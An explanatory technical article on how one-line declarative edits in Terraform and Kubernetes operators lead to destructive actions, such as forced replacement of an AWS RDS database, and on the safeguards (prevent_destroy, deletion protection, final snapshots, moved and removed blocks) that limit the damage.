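# Destructive actions behind declarative edits: Kubernetes operators, Terraform providers and forced replacement

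## From a declared change to the actions that carry it out

With Terraform and Kubernetes, an engineer describes in text files how servers, databases and networks should be set up, and the software changes the real systems to match. Suppose one line in a Terraform file specifies a database property that the cloud service can set only when it creates the database. If an engineer changes that line and a colleague approves the edit, Terraform deletes the running database with its data and creates an empty one with the new value, unless some protection blocks the replacement.

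Neither of them typed a command to delete anything. Terraform derived the deletion from a difference between the file and the running database in the value of one property. Under a rule in Terraform's code for that cloud service, this property cannot change on an existing database, so a new value requires a new database.

### Desired state and reconciliation

Engineers call the written description the *desired state*. A *controller* is a program that repeatedly compares the desired state with the actual state and acts to reduce any difference between them. Each round is called a *reconciliation*. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat, which switches equipment on or off to bring a room closer to the temperature a person has set.

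Suppose a database is configured to run as three copies, or replicas, on three machines. If one machine fails, the controller starts another replica to restore the count to three. If an engineer later changes the three in the file to a two, the controller shuts one replica down. The code does not distinguish whether a machine failure or an edit caused the mismatch between the file and the running replicas.

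Even a small correction can take several steps. According to Gu's doctoral dissertation, *Reliable Cloud System Management* (2026), adding a replica may require the controller to reserve a place for the new copy to run, start the database there, and then update the system's membership to include it. Whoever changes the replica count doesn't need to know these steps. Lublinsky, Jennings and Spišaková (2022), in *A Kubernetes 'Bridge' operator between cloud and external resources*, count this as an advantage of declarative systems, because users define only the end state and the software works out the commands. It also allows a reviewer to approve an edit without learning what the edit will do.

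Kubernetes controllers run continuously. Terraform compares the declared state with the actual state only when a person or an automated pipeline starts it, and it prints its planned actions before carrying them out, so it is easier to follow.

### Terraform: configuration, state file, provider, plan, apply

A Terraform *configuration* is a set of text files with a block for each object, such as a server, network or database. The *state file* records which real objects belong to which blocks, for example by linking a database's block to a particular database in one cloud account. Terraform proposes to destroy an object if its block disappears from the configuration while its entry remains in the state file. It proposes to create an object if the block remains but the entry is missing, even if a real one is already running.

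Terraform reaches each cloud or service through a *provider*, a plugin that translates the configuration into calls to that service. The provider also defines which attributes can change on an existing object and which require a new object. Terraform cannot compute anything useful without providers, and users install them before the first plan in *Create a Terraform plan*, a tutorial from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp.

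The *plan* is the list of actions that Terraform proposes. By default, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform produces it in this order:

1. It reads the current state of the objects that already exist, so that its records are up to date.
2. It compares the configuration with those records and notes the differences.
3. It proposes actions that should make the real objects match the configuration.

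A Terraform plan lists proposed actions without carrying them out. In the printed plan, `-/+` in front of an object means that Terraform will destroy it and create it again when the plan is applied. HashiCorp's *Recreate resources overview* shows this for a virtual machine. The command `terraform apply` carries out the actions. A user can save a plan to a file and pass it to `apply`, or run `apply` alone, in which case Terraform computes a new plan and asks for approval. An unsaved plan is *speculative*, meaning that it describes an effect but Terraform will not execute that particular list of actions later.

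HashiCorp warns that a Terraform plan may be incomplete or wrong if the user saves time by turning off the step that reads real objects. Even with that step on, a plan does not cover what happens inside an object. HashiCorp notes that Terraform cannot detect a software crash inside a virtual machine that is still running, because it manages only the machine. Similarly, a plan can list an update to an existing database without listing the restart that the update causes.

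### Kubernetes: API server, custom resources and operators

Kubernetes runs applications on a group of machines called a *cluster*. The applications run in *Pods*, each of which holds one or more containers, which are programs bundled with the files they need. Every change to the cluster's objects goes through the *API server*, which checks and stores the objects users submit. An object normally has a `spec` section that holds its desired state. Controllers watch the stored objects and act on them.

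Often one controller's output is another component's input. The controller for Jobs (tasks that run once and stop) asks the API server for new Pods, and software on the individual machines then runs their containers. Other controllers act on systems outside the cluster. In the system that Lublinsky and colleagues built, a user can stop a job on a separate supercomputing cluster by writing a kill signal into a Kubernetes object.

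Kubernetes has no built-in notion of a PostgreSQL cluster or a message queue. To add one, an administrator installs a *custom resource definition*, which gives the new kind of object a name and a schema (the list of its fields and their types). Users can then create objects of that kind, called *custom resources*. On their own, custom resources only let people store and retrieve structured data, as Kubernetes' *Custom Resources* explains. To have any effect, they need an *operator*, a controller that manages a particular application through its custom resources.

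Kubernetes' *Operator pattern* illustrates this with an imaginary database, SampleDB. The user only has to edit a SampleDB object, and the operator carries out the change. When a user adds an object, the operator creates persistent volume claims to reserve storage, a StatefulSet to keep the database's Pods running, and a Job to handle the initial configuration. When a user deletes the object, the operator takes a snapshot and then removes the StatefulSet and the storage volumes. If the database is running an old version, the operator creates Jobs to upgrade it.

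The schema lists fields but none of these actions, and someone editing a field can't expect to find a separate piece of code for it. According to Gu, operators offer hundreds or thousands of properties and handle them all in a single reconciliation function, so the effect of one property can depend on the others and on the system's current state.

Two further mechanisms govern deletion. An *owner reference* links a dependent object to its owner by the owner's name and unique identifier (UID). Kubernetes sets most of these links itself. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* gives the example of a ReplicaSet, which keeps a chosen number of identical Pods running and owns them. Deleting the ReplicaSet also deletes its Pods. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* explains that, by default, the API server deletes the owner immediately and a background process then deletes the dependents. A request to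 delete one object can therefore remove many, unless the user explicitly asks to keep the dependents.

A *finalizer* is a mark on an object that delays its removal until a controller has cleaned up. When the API server receives a request to delete the object, it adds a deletion timestamp but keeps the object. Each responsible controller then cleans up and removes its finalizer, and the API server removes the object once no finalizers remain. Kubernetes uses a finalizer to stop people from removing a storage volume that a Pod is still using.

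The delay does not let users cancel the deletion, though. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* states that after requesting an object's deletion, a user can only let it finish and create a similar object. The clean-up may also be the destructive part, for instance when a controller deletes a cloud database because someone deleted the Kubernetes object that represents it.

### GitOps

Many teams keep the desired state in a Git repository, where colleagues review each change as a pull request before merging it. TechTarget describes *GitOps* as running the whole cluster by changing these records in version control. A controller, commonly Argo CD or Flux, watches the repository and applies merged changes. Many teams also let it *prune* (delete live objects whose descriptions have been removed from the repository).

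Under this arrangement, the editor never issues the command that changes a running system. The merge is the last human step, after which a chain of controllers applies the change with its own credentials. The editor may also be an AI agent, which Gu counts among the "users" who set an operator's desired state. An agent that can write to the repository but has no database password or cluster access can still cause the database to be deleted if its change is merged.

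### What a reviewer can look at

Every pull request has a *text diff*, the set of lines added and removed in the files. It shows how the desired state changes but not the actions that carry out the change.

A reviewer can also ask the software to compute a preview. In Terraform this is the plan, and in Kubernetes it is a *dry run*, a request that the API server checks as if it were real but does not store. According to Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in default values, validates the object, applies any extra checks and automatic modifications that the cluster's administrators have installed, and returns the result. The command `kubectl diff` compares that result with the live object. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends dry runs for checking the custom resources that Knative adds to Kubernetes.

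A Terraform plan previews a change by listing the actions Terraform would take on real objects. A Kubernetes dry run instead returns the object as the server would store it. Because the server does not actually store the object, no operator acts on it, and the result does not show the actions an operator would take.

The third thing is the record of what the software did, found in logs and in the systems themselves. A reviewer has this record only after the software has acted.

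Suppose SampleDB has a version field and a pull request changes it from 15 to 16. The text diff shows that change, and `kubectl diff` shows the same change, perhaps with some defaults. After the merge, the GitOps controller submits the object, and the operator detects that the database is running an old version and creates a Job to upgrade it. The upgrade may take the database offline, and it may rewrite the data into a format that version 15 cannot read. Neither diff shows these possibilities. If Terraform managed this database through a cloud provider, the plan would at least list the action on the database as an update or a replacement.

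A preview can also become outdated, because a colleague may alter the real system between the review and the apply. HashiCorp therefore tells teams that review speculative plans to check the final plan again before they apply it. For Kubernetes operators, Gu envisions precise models of each system's management operations that an operator could use to test a step before touching the live system. These models are a research direction, and reviewers cannot use them yet.

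### Documented behaviour and bugs

An operator may work exactly as documented and still destroy something its owner wanted to keep, because the person who made the edit did not foresee the effect. For example, SampleDB's operator removes the storage volumes of any SampleDB object that a user deletes. Someone who deletes the object hoping to restart a stuck database loses the live volumes and has to recover from the snapshot, even though the operator's code has no bug.

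Destructive actions can also result from bugs, such as one Gu reports in a MongoDB operator. The operator's out-of-date view still included a StatefulSet from an old cluster, marked with a deletion timestamp. The operator treated that timestamp as a request to delete the current MongoDB cluster, so it deleted the new StatefulSet along with the persistent volume claims, and the data was permanently lost. Checking the StatefulSet's UID would have exposed the error.

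The safeguard that could have worked depends on whether the deletion was documented behavior or a bug. Someone who reads the operator's documentation before merging a change can learn that deleting an object also deletes its storage. Reading the documentation would not have revealed the MongoDB bug, so users needed a corrected operator and, until they had one, a backup or a block on volume deletion.

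How often each kind occurs is hard to establish. Gu examined 412 failures in 13 Kubernetes operators and attributed 8.7% to misuse. The rest came from defects in the operators, in their interactions with other systems, or in the scripts that install them. But the sample included only closed, fixed issues from the projects' trackers and excluded user questions. A user who loses data to documented behaviour is likely to get an explanation rather than a fix, so the sample probably misses many such losses. The study is better evidence of how much damage bugs do. Of the 215 failures that arose in the operators' interactions with other systems or with users, 50.2% took the managed system down completely and 3.3% lost data.

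Some cases don't fit neatly into this division. In one that Gu describes, users set a list of health checks to empty because they wanted no checks, but the operator treated the empty list as unset and applied its default checks. Gu classifies this as an operator failure and attributes it to an ambiguous interface, because an empty value can be either a choice or an omission. Unless the documentation defines what an empty list means, the operator's developers and its users can each claim to have read the field correctly.

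## One Amazon database, three one-line Terraform edits

Amazon's Relational Database Service (RDS) runs databases on servers that Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains. In Terraform, one such database is a *resource* (an object that a configuration block manages) of the type `aws_db_instance`. The block below adapts a sample from HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances*:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "education" {
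  identifier                  = "education"
  engine                      = "postgres"
  engine_version              = "14"
  instance_class              = "db.t3.micro"
  allocated_storage           = 5
  storage_encrypted           = false
  allow_major_version_upgrade = true
  apply_immediately           = false
  # username, password and network settings
}
```

Suppose three engineers each open a pull request that replaces one line of this block. One turns on encryption of the stored data, another upgrades the database from PostgreSQL 14 to 15, and the third asks for a larger server.

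The encryption edit causes Terraform to plan to delete the database and create an empty one. The version edit keeps the database and its data but interrupts service during the upgrade, and changing the number back does not undo the upgrade. The server-size edit seems to do nothing when Terraform applies it, but the database restarts some days later.

Pulumi's *Instance* (2026) describes the arguments that produce these differences, with their defaults. Pulumi is another infrastructure tool. Its AWS package builds on the Terraform provider, so it has the same arguments spelled differently, such as `applyImmediately` for `apply_immediately`.

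### The edits and their plans

The plans below are abridged illustrations in Terraform's format, where a tilde marks a value or an object that changes. This is the encryption edit, followed by its plan:

```diff
-  storage_encrypted = false
+  storage_encrypted = true
```

```text
  # aws_db_instance.education must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "education" {
      ~ endpoint          = "education.(...):5432" -> (known after apply)
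      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The comment `# forces replacement` marks the attribute that causes the replacement. The plan's last line counts the replacement twice, as an addition and as a destruction. In a HashiCorp tutorial that creates a new virtual machine, that line also begins with "1 to add", so a reviewer has to read to the third number, the number to destroy, to tell a new object from a replaced one.

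Nothing in the text diff suggests a deletion, and the edit looks like a clear improvement. When a database is encrypted, AWS also encrypts its logs, backups and snapshots, and client applications need no changes. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing aws_db_instance when trying to add storage_encrypted*, a user describes adding the one line for a running PostgreSQL database and finding that Terraform planned to destroy it. The `prevent_destroy` setting in the block made Terraform stop with an error.

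The version edit produces a much milder plan:

```diff
-  engine_version = "14"
+  engine_version = "15"
```

```text
  # aws_db_instance.education will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_db_instance" "education" {
      ~ engine_version = "14" -> "15"
    }

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

HashiCorp's *Upgrade RDS major version* says that a new major engine version is applied in place, although some web pages claim that it forces replacement. The mistake may come from the *parameter group*, a separate AWS object that holds a database's configuration settings. Each group belongs to a family, such as `postgres14`, that has to match the major version, and changing the family forces Terraform to replace the group. If a team maintains its own parameter group, the upgrade plan therefore includes destroying that group, but Terraform keeps the database.

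Upgrading the database and its parameter group together would fail by default. The database's block refers to the group, so Terraform would try to delete the old group first, while the running database still used it. HashiCorp's tutorial avoids this with the `create_before_destroy` setting, which makes Terraform create the new group, upgrade the database, and then delete the old group.

*RDS Module*, from Gruntwork, a company that sells ready-made Terraform modules, says the provider cannot detach the old parameter group and attach the new one at the same time. It therefore tells users to move the database to AWS's default group first and upgrade in a second apply. HashiCorp's tutorial dates from the time of PostgreSQL 12.7 and 13.3, so its one-step method is worth testing on a copy of the database first.

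In Terraform, an "in-place" update means only that the database instance is kept. By default, RDS makes the change on that instance, which can interrupt service, as Pulumi warns. HashiCorp allows up to 20 minutes for upgrading a small sample database. The `blue_green_update` argument reduces the interruption by having RDS prepare the change on a copy and then switch over. It works only for MySQL, MariaDB and PostgreSQL databases without replicas, and it requires automated backups, which the provider leaves off unless the user sets a retention period.

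RDS does not downgrade a database engine. If an engineer reverts the pull request, Terraform plans another harmless-looking in-place update, from version 15 to 14, and AWS rejects it during the apply. HashiCorp therefore takes a snapshot (a saved copy of the database) before upgrading. To return to version 14, a team has to restore that snapshot as a new database, losing whatever the application wrote after the snapshot was taken.

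This edit does have one safeguard, because AWS accepts a new major version only if `allow_major_version_upgrade` is true. The sample block already contains that line, so the upgrade takes a single edit. Otherwise the engineer would have to add it, and the reviewer would see "major version upgrade" in the text diff. Reviewers don't get this warning if a team leaves the setting on permanently.

The server-size edit has the same kind of plan as the version edit:

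```diff
-  instance_class = "db.t3.micro"
+  instance_class = "db.t3.small"
```

```text
  # aws_db_instance.education will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_db_instance" "education" {
      ~ instance_class = "db.t3.micro" -> "db.t3.small"
    }

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Changing the server's size restarts the database, and `apply_immediately` determines when. It defaults to false, so AWS accepts the change at once but carries it out in the next maintenance window, a weekly period that the user can choose. If the window were `Mon:00:00-Mon:03:00`, Pulumi's example, and an engineer applied the edit on a Tuesday, Terraform would report success that day and the database would restart early the following Monday. By then, the engineer may no longer connect the outage with the edit.

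Until then the configuration and the real database differ, and Pulumi warns that the provider may report this difference during planning. A colleague who runs a plan on Thursday can see the change of server size listed again and conclude that the first apply failed. Setting `apply_immediately` to true in response would restart the database during working hours. RDS also carries out pending changes when someone applies a different change immediately, so an unrelated edit can bring the restart forward.

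The same argument controls when the upgrade to PostgreSQL 15 happens. With the sample block as written, the upgrade would also wait for the maintenance window. Neither plan shows the time of the change or any interruption.

### From a changed attribute to a delete and a create

The planned deletion comes from a mark on `storage_encrypted` in the provider's code. In SDKv2, the older of two libraries for writing providers, the developer sets a field named `ForceNew`:

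```go
"storage_encrypted": {
    // type and other properties
    ForceNew: true,
},
```

In the newer library, the plugin framework, the developer attaches `RequiresReplace` to the attribute. This is a *plan modifier*, code that adjusts the planned change. HashiCorp's migration guide *ForceNew* treats it as equivalent to the old library's `ForceNew` setting. With either one, Terraform destroys and recreates the resource when the attribute's value changes, unless the attribute is *computed*, meaning that the provider supplies its value.

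Someone replied to the forum user by pointing to the `ForceNew` line for `storage_encrypted` in the AWS provider's source code. The replier, who had little experience with AWS, could not say whether AWS itself required a new database. The line was still enough to predict Terraform's behaviour, because Terraform has no other source of information about what AWS permits.

During planning and applying, the mark takes effect in these steps:

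1. Terraform has the provider read the real database, which returns `storage_encrypted` as false.
2. Terraform sends the provider the database's current values together with the values from the configuration.
3. The provider compares them and finds that `storage_encrypted` differs and carries the mark. It returns the planned values along with a list of the attributes that require replacement. In the protocol between Terraform and its providers, this list is the field `requires_replace`.
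4. Because the list is not empty and the database already exists, Terraform changes the planned action from an update to a delete and a create. It then has the provider plan once more as if no database existed. Values that AWS assigns, such as the network address, become "known after apply".
5. When a person or pipeline applies the plan, Terraform calls the provider's delete function for the old database, waits for the deletion to finish, and calls the create function with the values from the configuration.

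No step copies any data. The create function receives only the values in the block, and AWS uses them to build a PostgreSQL server without the application's tables or rows. If the block contains `snapshot_identifier`, AWS instead creates the database from an existing snapshot. A value that forces replacement can also change without an edit to the database's block. In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a forum user describes `storage_encrypted` going from false to true after a minor change unrelated to the database.

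Google Cloud's *Best practices*, a guide for contributors to Google's Terraform provider, covers fields that can change in place only under certain conditions. For these fields, the developer leaves out the fixed `ForceNew` mark, writes ordinary update code, and adds a function named `CustomizeDiff`, which runs during planning and calls `diff.ForceNew` if the conditions for an in-place update do not hold. In Google's provider, for example, a disk can be enlarged in place, but reducing its size forces a replacement. A reviewer with a list of immutable fields could still misjudge such an edit, because the outcome also depends on the old and new values.

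Google treats it as a bug if a field that can never change in place isn't marked as forcing replacement. In complex cases, it prefers always marking the field to writing conditional code, so that users can apply their configurations.

This preference puts finishing the apply ahead of keeping the object, which is reasonable for a firewall rule but dangerous for a database. Google advises contributors to add a separate `deletion_protection` field, true by default, where an accidental change to a `ForceNew` field could cause unrecoverable data loss. Google Cloud's *Deletion behaviors* gives the same advice and describes the new default as an acceptable, small breaking change for existing users. For a new Terraform resource, the default should be true even if Google's own API defaults to false. AWS's provider leaves deletion protection off by default, so how much protection the defaults give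 depends on the cloud.

### What survives the deletion

Four arguments largely determine what remains of the old RDS database after a forced replacement. The defaults are those that Pulumi lists.

| Argument | Default | Effect on a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| `deletion_protection` | `false` | AWS refuses the deletion only if the value is `true`. |
| `skip_final_snapshot` | `false` | RDS takes a last snapshot first, but the user must supply a name in `final_snapshot_identifier`. |
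| `backup_retention_period` | `0` days | RDS makes no automated backups, so there are none to restore. |
| `delete_automated_backups` | `true` | RDS deletes any automated backups along with the database. |

Deletion protection is on by default for a database created in AWS's web console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, but off for one that Terraform creates from a block that omits the argument. A company can therefore have protected test databases that its staff created by hand and an unprotected production database managed by Terraform.

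The sample block omits all four arguments as well as the snapshot name. Applying the encryption edit to it would fail before AWS deletes anything, because the provider has to request a final snapshot and has no name for it. An easy way to get rid of the error is to set `skip_final_snapshot` to true, as both Pulumi's basic example and the forum user's block do.

If the block does name the final snapshot, RDS saves it and deletes the database, and Terraform creates the empty replacement. The application is then broken, but a team can restore the data from the snapshot to another instance. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* lists an error for a snapshot name already in use, so a later replacement with the same name would fail. RDS also cannot take a final snapshot of a database in a failed state, and AWS allows its deletion only if the caller skips the snapshot.

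With `skip_final_snapshot` set to true, recovery depends on other copies. Under the default for `delete_automated_backups`, RDS deletes the automated backups along with the database, even if the team had set a seven-day retention period, and AWS states that nobody can recover them. To keep them, the team must set that argument to false before the deletion. Manual snapshots survive, as do automated backups that RDS has replicated to another AWS region. If the database had read replicas (read-only copies that RDS keeps up to date) in the same region, RDS promotes each one to an independent database, which may hold nearly all the data. AWS also advises customers to contact its support team immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days after the deletion request.

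A safer value for any of these settings has to go through its own apply before the edit that forces replacement. Terraform deletes the old database using the values in the state file, which come from the last apply. If an engineer sets `skip_final_snapshot` to false in the same pull request that turns on encryption, the deletion still uses the old value and RDS takes no snapshot.

### Creating the new database first

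By default Terraform destroys the old object before it creates the new one. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* describes a setting that reverses the order:

```hcl
  lifecycle {
    create_before_destroy = true
  }
```

The printed plan then marks the object with `+/-` instead of `-/+`. For a web server that stores no data itself, the reversed order avoids most of the downtime because the new server is running before Terraform destroys the old one.

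The sample database has the fixed identifier `education`, and AWS allows only one RDS instance with a given identifier per account and region. With `create_before_destroy`, Terraform would try to create a second `education` while the first still existed. AWS would reject the request, and the apply would fail with the old database intact. HashiCorp makes the setting optional partly because many kinds of objects need unique names. AWS's own declarative tool, CloudFormation, has the same problem. In *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*, a forum user reports that CloudFormation refused an update because it required replacing a database with a custom name.

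An engineer can remove the conflict by omitting the identifier, so that the provider generates a random one, or by setting `identifier_prefix`, to which the provider adds a unique ending. The replacement then succeeds. For a database, this is worse than the error, because Terraform creates an empty database, points anything in the configuration that refers to the database's address to the new one, and deletes the original without copying its data. Creating the new database first only shortens the gap between the two.

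The setting has two less obvious effects. Terraform also applies it to resources the database depends on, such as a parameter group, and HashiCorp notes that users can't turn it off there because that would make the order of operations circular. The setting also stops Terraform from running a resource's destroy-time *provisioner*, a script that normally runs when Terraform destroys the resource. Turning on `create_before_destroy` therefore disables any last-minute backup command a team keeps in such a script.

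### Refusing to destroy

With `prevent_destroy = true` in a resource's `lifecycle` block, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the object. HashiCorp recommends the setting for objects that are hard to reproduce, such as databases. It blocks the encryption edit and the command `terraform destroy`, which otherwise deletes everything in a configuration. It does not block in-place updates, so the upgrade to PostgreSQL 15 and the restart on a larger server still go ahead.

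The forum user's block had `prevent_destroy` and `deletion_protection` on, and `skip_final_snapshot` set to true. According to Terraform's error message, the user could either disable `prevent_destroy` or use the `-target` option to limit the plan to other objects. If the user had disabled `prevent_destroy` and applied the plan, AWS would still have refused to delete the database because deletion protection was on. If the user had then cleared that error by turning off deletion protection too, RDS would have deleted the database without a final snapshot.

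HashiCorp advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly, since it makes some legitimate changes impossible to apply. Teams that use one configuration for test and production databases also cannot easily limit it to production. The value has to be a literal `true` or `false`, not a variable, because Terraform processes lifecycle settings too early to evaluate expressions.

The larger gap is that `prevent_destroy` doesn't protect the database when the whole block is removed. Terraform reads the setting from the configuration, so if an engineer deletes the `aws_db_instance` block, the setting disappears too, and Terraform plans to destroy the database because its entry is still in the state file. The reviewer can see `prevent_destroy = true` among the removed lines in the text diff.

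AWS's deletion protection does not have this gap, because AWS stores the setting with the database itself and it remains in force after the block is gone. It also blocks deletions made in the console or with another tool, and someone has to turn it off in a separate modification before the database can be deleted. For a production database it makes sense to use `prevent_destroy` as well, because it produces an error while Terraform is still planning.

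An engineer who wants Terraform to stop managing a database without deleting it can replace the resource block with a `removed` block:

```hcl
removed {
  from = aws_db_instance.education
  lifecycle {
    destroy = false
  }
}
```

Terraform then deletes the entry from the state file and leaves the database running. Google's provider does something similar for certain resources when their `deletion_policy` field is set to `ABANDON`. These rules for `prevent_destroy` and `removed` apply to Terraform 1.12. They may differ in later releases and in OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform, so teams using either should check the rules for their version.

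### Encrypting the database without losing the data

The usual method builds an encrypted copy beside the old database and keeps the old one until the copy works. Fugue's *RDS instances should be encrypted (AWS-managed or customer-managed KMS CMKs)*, a rule from a cloud-security company, gives the steps on the AWS side:

1. Take a snapshot of the unencrypted database.
2. Copy the snapshot, and specify an encryption key for the copy.
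3. Restore the encrypted copy to a new database instance.
4. Point the application to the new instance.
5. Set `storage_encrypted` to true in the Terraform configuration.

The new database will be missing anything the application writes to the old one after the snapshot, so a team has to stop writes before the first step or transfer the later changes separately.

The second step is easy to overlook. In the thread *I'm creating a RDS mysql instance from a snapshot*, a Pulumi user describes restoring a MySQL database from the original snapshot with `storage_encrypted` set to true. AWS created the new instance without an error or a warning, but left it unencrypted. Pulumi then planned another replacement on every later run, because the configuration specified encryption and the database had none, which the user called a replacement loop. An automated pipeline that applied those plans without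 review would delete the database on each run and rebuild it from the same increasingly old snapshot.

The fifth step also needs care because, after the restore, the state file still links the block `education` to the old, unencrypted database. If an engineer changes only `storage_encrypted` in that block, Terraform again proposes to destroy the old database and create an empty one. To avoid this, the engineer first has to link the block to the restored database in the state file.

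One way is to write a second resource block, say `education_encrypted`, and an `import` block that links it to the encrypted instance. The same edit swaps the old resource block for a `removed` block with `destroy = false`. A correct plan then shows one object to import and none to add or destroy. If it lists a replacement, some attribute in the new block does not match the instance that AWS restored, and the engineer can correct it before applying anything.

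Terraform can also carry out the replacement itself. If the engineer sets `snapshot_identifier` to the name of the encrypted copy in the same edit that sets `storage_encrypted` to true, the new database starts with the snapshot's data. This takes less work and keeps the identifier `education`. But Terraform deletes the old database before anyone has tested the new one, and if the restore fails, the application has no database until someone fixes the problem. With the separate instance, the team can test the new database while the original still exists, then delete the original in a later edit whose stated purpose is the deletion.

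## Terraform replacements that no edit asked for

Terraform can replace an object even when nobody has edited its block. Many values in a block come from elsewhere, such as a query to the cloud, a position in a list or another object's ID, and the provider's code determines how they are interpreted. If one of these values changes in an attribute that forces replacement, Terraform replaces the object as if someone had edited the attribute by hand.

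### A lookup returns a newer image

A virtual server on AWS starts from an *Amazon Machine Image* (AMI), a template for its disk that includes an operating system. Publishers release new images often, each with a new ID, so many configurations find the ID through a *data source*, a block that reads information without managing any object:

```hcl
data "aws_ami" "ubuntu" {
  most_recent = true
  owners      = ["099720109477"]  # the publisher of Ubuntu
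  filter {
    name   = "name"
    values = ["ubuntu/images/hvm-ssd/ubuntu-focal-20.04-amd64-server-*"]
  }
}

resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami           = data.aws_ami.ubuntu.id
  instance_type = "t3.micro"
}
```

Terraform repeats the lookup whenever it makes a plan. After the publisher releases a new image, the lookup returns a different ID. An existing server cannot switch images, as HashiCorp's *Change infrastructure* explains, so Terraform plans a new server:

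```text
  # aws_instance.web must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_instance" "web" {
      ~ ami = "ami-0aaa(...)" -> "ami-0bbb(...)" # forces replacement
    }
```

Terraform can plan to replace a server when the text diff is empty or shows an unrelated edit. This happened to Alko89 (*Handle changed image AMI on AWS*), who had built two servers from a training course's example. In *Lifecycle block throws error*, another forum user describes adding a server and finding that Terraform planned to delete the ones already running. Newcomers easily pick up the `most_recent` lookup because HashiCorp's beginner tutorial, *Manage infrastructure*, uses one.

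The `owners` line matters too. Datadog's *Resource pulls latest AMI images without a filter* warns that without a suitable filter, a third party can publish an image that the lookup then returns. That third party could trigger the replacement and supply the new server's operating system.

The reply to Alko89 recommended the lifecycle setting `ignore_changes`:

```hcl
  lifecycle {
    ignore_changes = [ami]
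  }
```

According to HashiCorp, Terraform uses an attribute listed in `ignore_changes` when it creates an object but disregards it when it plans an update. New servers therefore get the latest image, but existing servers keep their old one until someone requests a replacement, for example with `terraform apply -replace='aws_instance.web'`. If an engineer deliberately changes the image in the configuration, the change appears in the text diff but not in the plan. With `ignore_changes = all`, Terraform still creates and destroys the object but never proposes an update to it.

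A team can instead name one exact image. The developers of GOV.UK, the British government's website, chose this in *AMI Lookups* (2017) because some of their machines needed manual deployment steps and an unplanned change of image caused trouble. They accepted that new machines might start from an older image with more security flaws, and relied on overnight patching to fix them. Naming the image also means that a decision to change it appears in the text diff, where a reviewer can see it.

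### Positions in a list

Terraform's `count` argument creates several copies of a resource and numbers them from zero. HashiCorp's *The count Meta-Argument* uses it to place one server in each subnet, a section of a private network. Here single letters stand for the subnet IDs:

```hcl
variable "subnet_ids" {
  type    = list(string)
  default = ["a", "b", "c", "d", "e"]
}

resource "aws_instance" "server" {
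  count     = length(var.subnet_ids)
  subnet_id = var.subnet_ids[count.index]
  # image and size
}
```

Suppose an engineer no longer needs the server in subnet b and removes `"b"` from the list. The state file identifies each server by its number, and every item after b has moved up one place:

| Server | Subnet now | Subnet after the edit | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| `server[0]` | a | a | none |
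| `server[1]` | b | c | replace |
| `server[2]` | c | d | replace |
| `server[3]` | d | e | replace |
| `server[4]` | e | none | destroy |

The AWS provider marks `subnet_id` as forcing replacement, so the plan ends with "3 to add, 0 to change, 4 to destroy", although the engineer wanted only one deletion. After the apply, each of the four remaining subnets contains one server, as intended, but three of those servers are new, and anything stored only on the destroyed servers' disks is gone.

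The text diff shows one item removed from a list. The plan shows all the replacements, but its explanation for the last server is that index 4 is out of range, which points to subnet e rather than b.

The damage is smaller if the shifted attribute can change in place. When HashiCorp removed the middle item from a list of five placeholder objects, Terraform planned to update two objects to match the shortened list and destroy the last one. This is still a serious problem for objects that hold data. In *How to remove the resource from specific index of count*, venkatchkala88 wanted to remove DB2, one of three Azure databases, but Terraform planned to delete DB3. The reply explained that Terraform treats copies made with `count` as equivalent.

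The `for_each` argument identifies each copy by a text key instead:

```hcl
resource "aws_instance" "server" {
  for_each  = toset(var.subnet_ids)
  subnet_id = each.value
  # image and size
}
```

The state file now lists `server["a"]`, `server["b"]` and so on. When the engineer removes b, only `server["b"]` loses its key, and the plan ends with "0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". However, Terraform needs the keys at plan time, and they may not be available yet if the same apply also creates the subnets. Cloud Posse's *Count vs For Each* gives this as a reason to keep using `count` in some modules.

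Adding `ignore_changes = [subnet_id]` to the version with `count` would be a mistake. Terraform would leave the first four servers in place and destroy `server[4]`, removing the server in subnet e instead of the unwanted one in subnet b.

### Renamed resources and modules

Terraform links a block to its real object through the block's address, such as `aws_instance.web`. Suppose an engineer gives the server a clearer name:

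```diff
-resource "aws_instance" "web" {
+resource "aws_instance" "frontend" {
```

The state file contains `aws_instance.web`, which no longer has a block in the configuration, and the configuration contains `aws_instance.frontend`, which has no entry in the state file. Terraform therefore plans to destroy one server and create another, although no property of the server has changed. It lists these as two separate actions, without the `-/+` sign or the comment `# forces replacement`, so a reviewer or script that searches for either of those will miss the replacement. The count at the end of the plan still shows one object to add and one to destroy.

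Like deleting the block, a rename defeats `prevent_destroy`, because the line now protects the new address. But a rename leaves the line unchanged in the file, so the text diff doesn't show that the old object has lost its protection.

A `moved` block records the rename:

```hcl
moved {
  from = aws_instance.web
  to   = aws_instance.frontend
}
```

Terraform then assigns the existing state entry to the new address before it compares any values. If nothing else has changed, the plan reports the move and has nothing to add, change or destroy. A `moved` block also works for a *module*, a reusable group of blocks that Terraform addresses by name. A team can also use `moved` blocks to switch from `count` to `for_each`, with one from `server[0]` to `server["a"]`, another from `server[1]` to `server["b"]`, and so on. Without those blocks, Terraform would destroy and recreate all five servers.

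A `moved` block preserves Terraform's link to an object but doesn't prevent a changed value from forcing a replacement. In *Issues with Terraform Moved block forcing replacement*, a user moved Azure virtual machines to a newer version of a module and recorded the move correctly, but Terraform still planned to replace the machines. Their administrator password came from a `random_string` resource whose value had changed, and Azure's provider replaces a virtual machine when its password changes.

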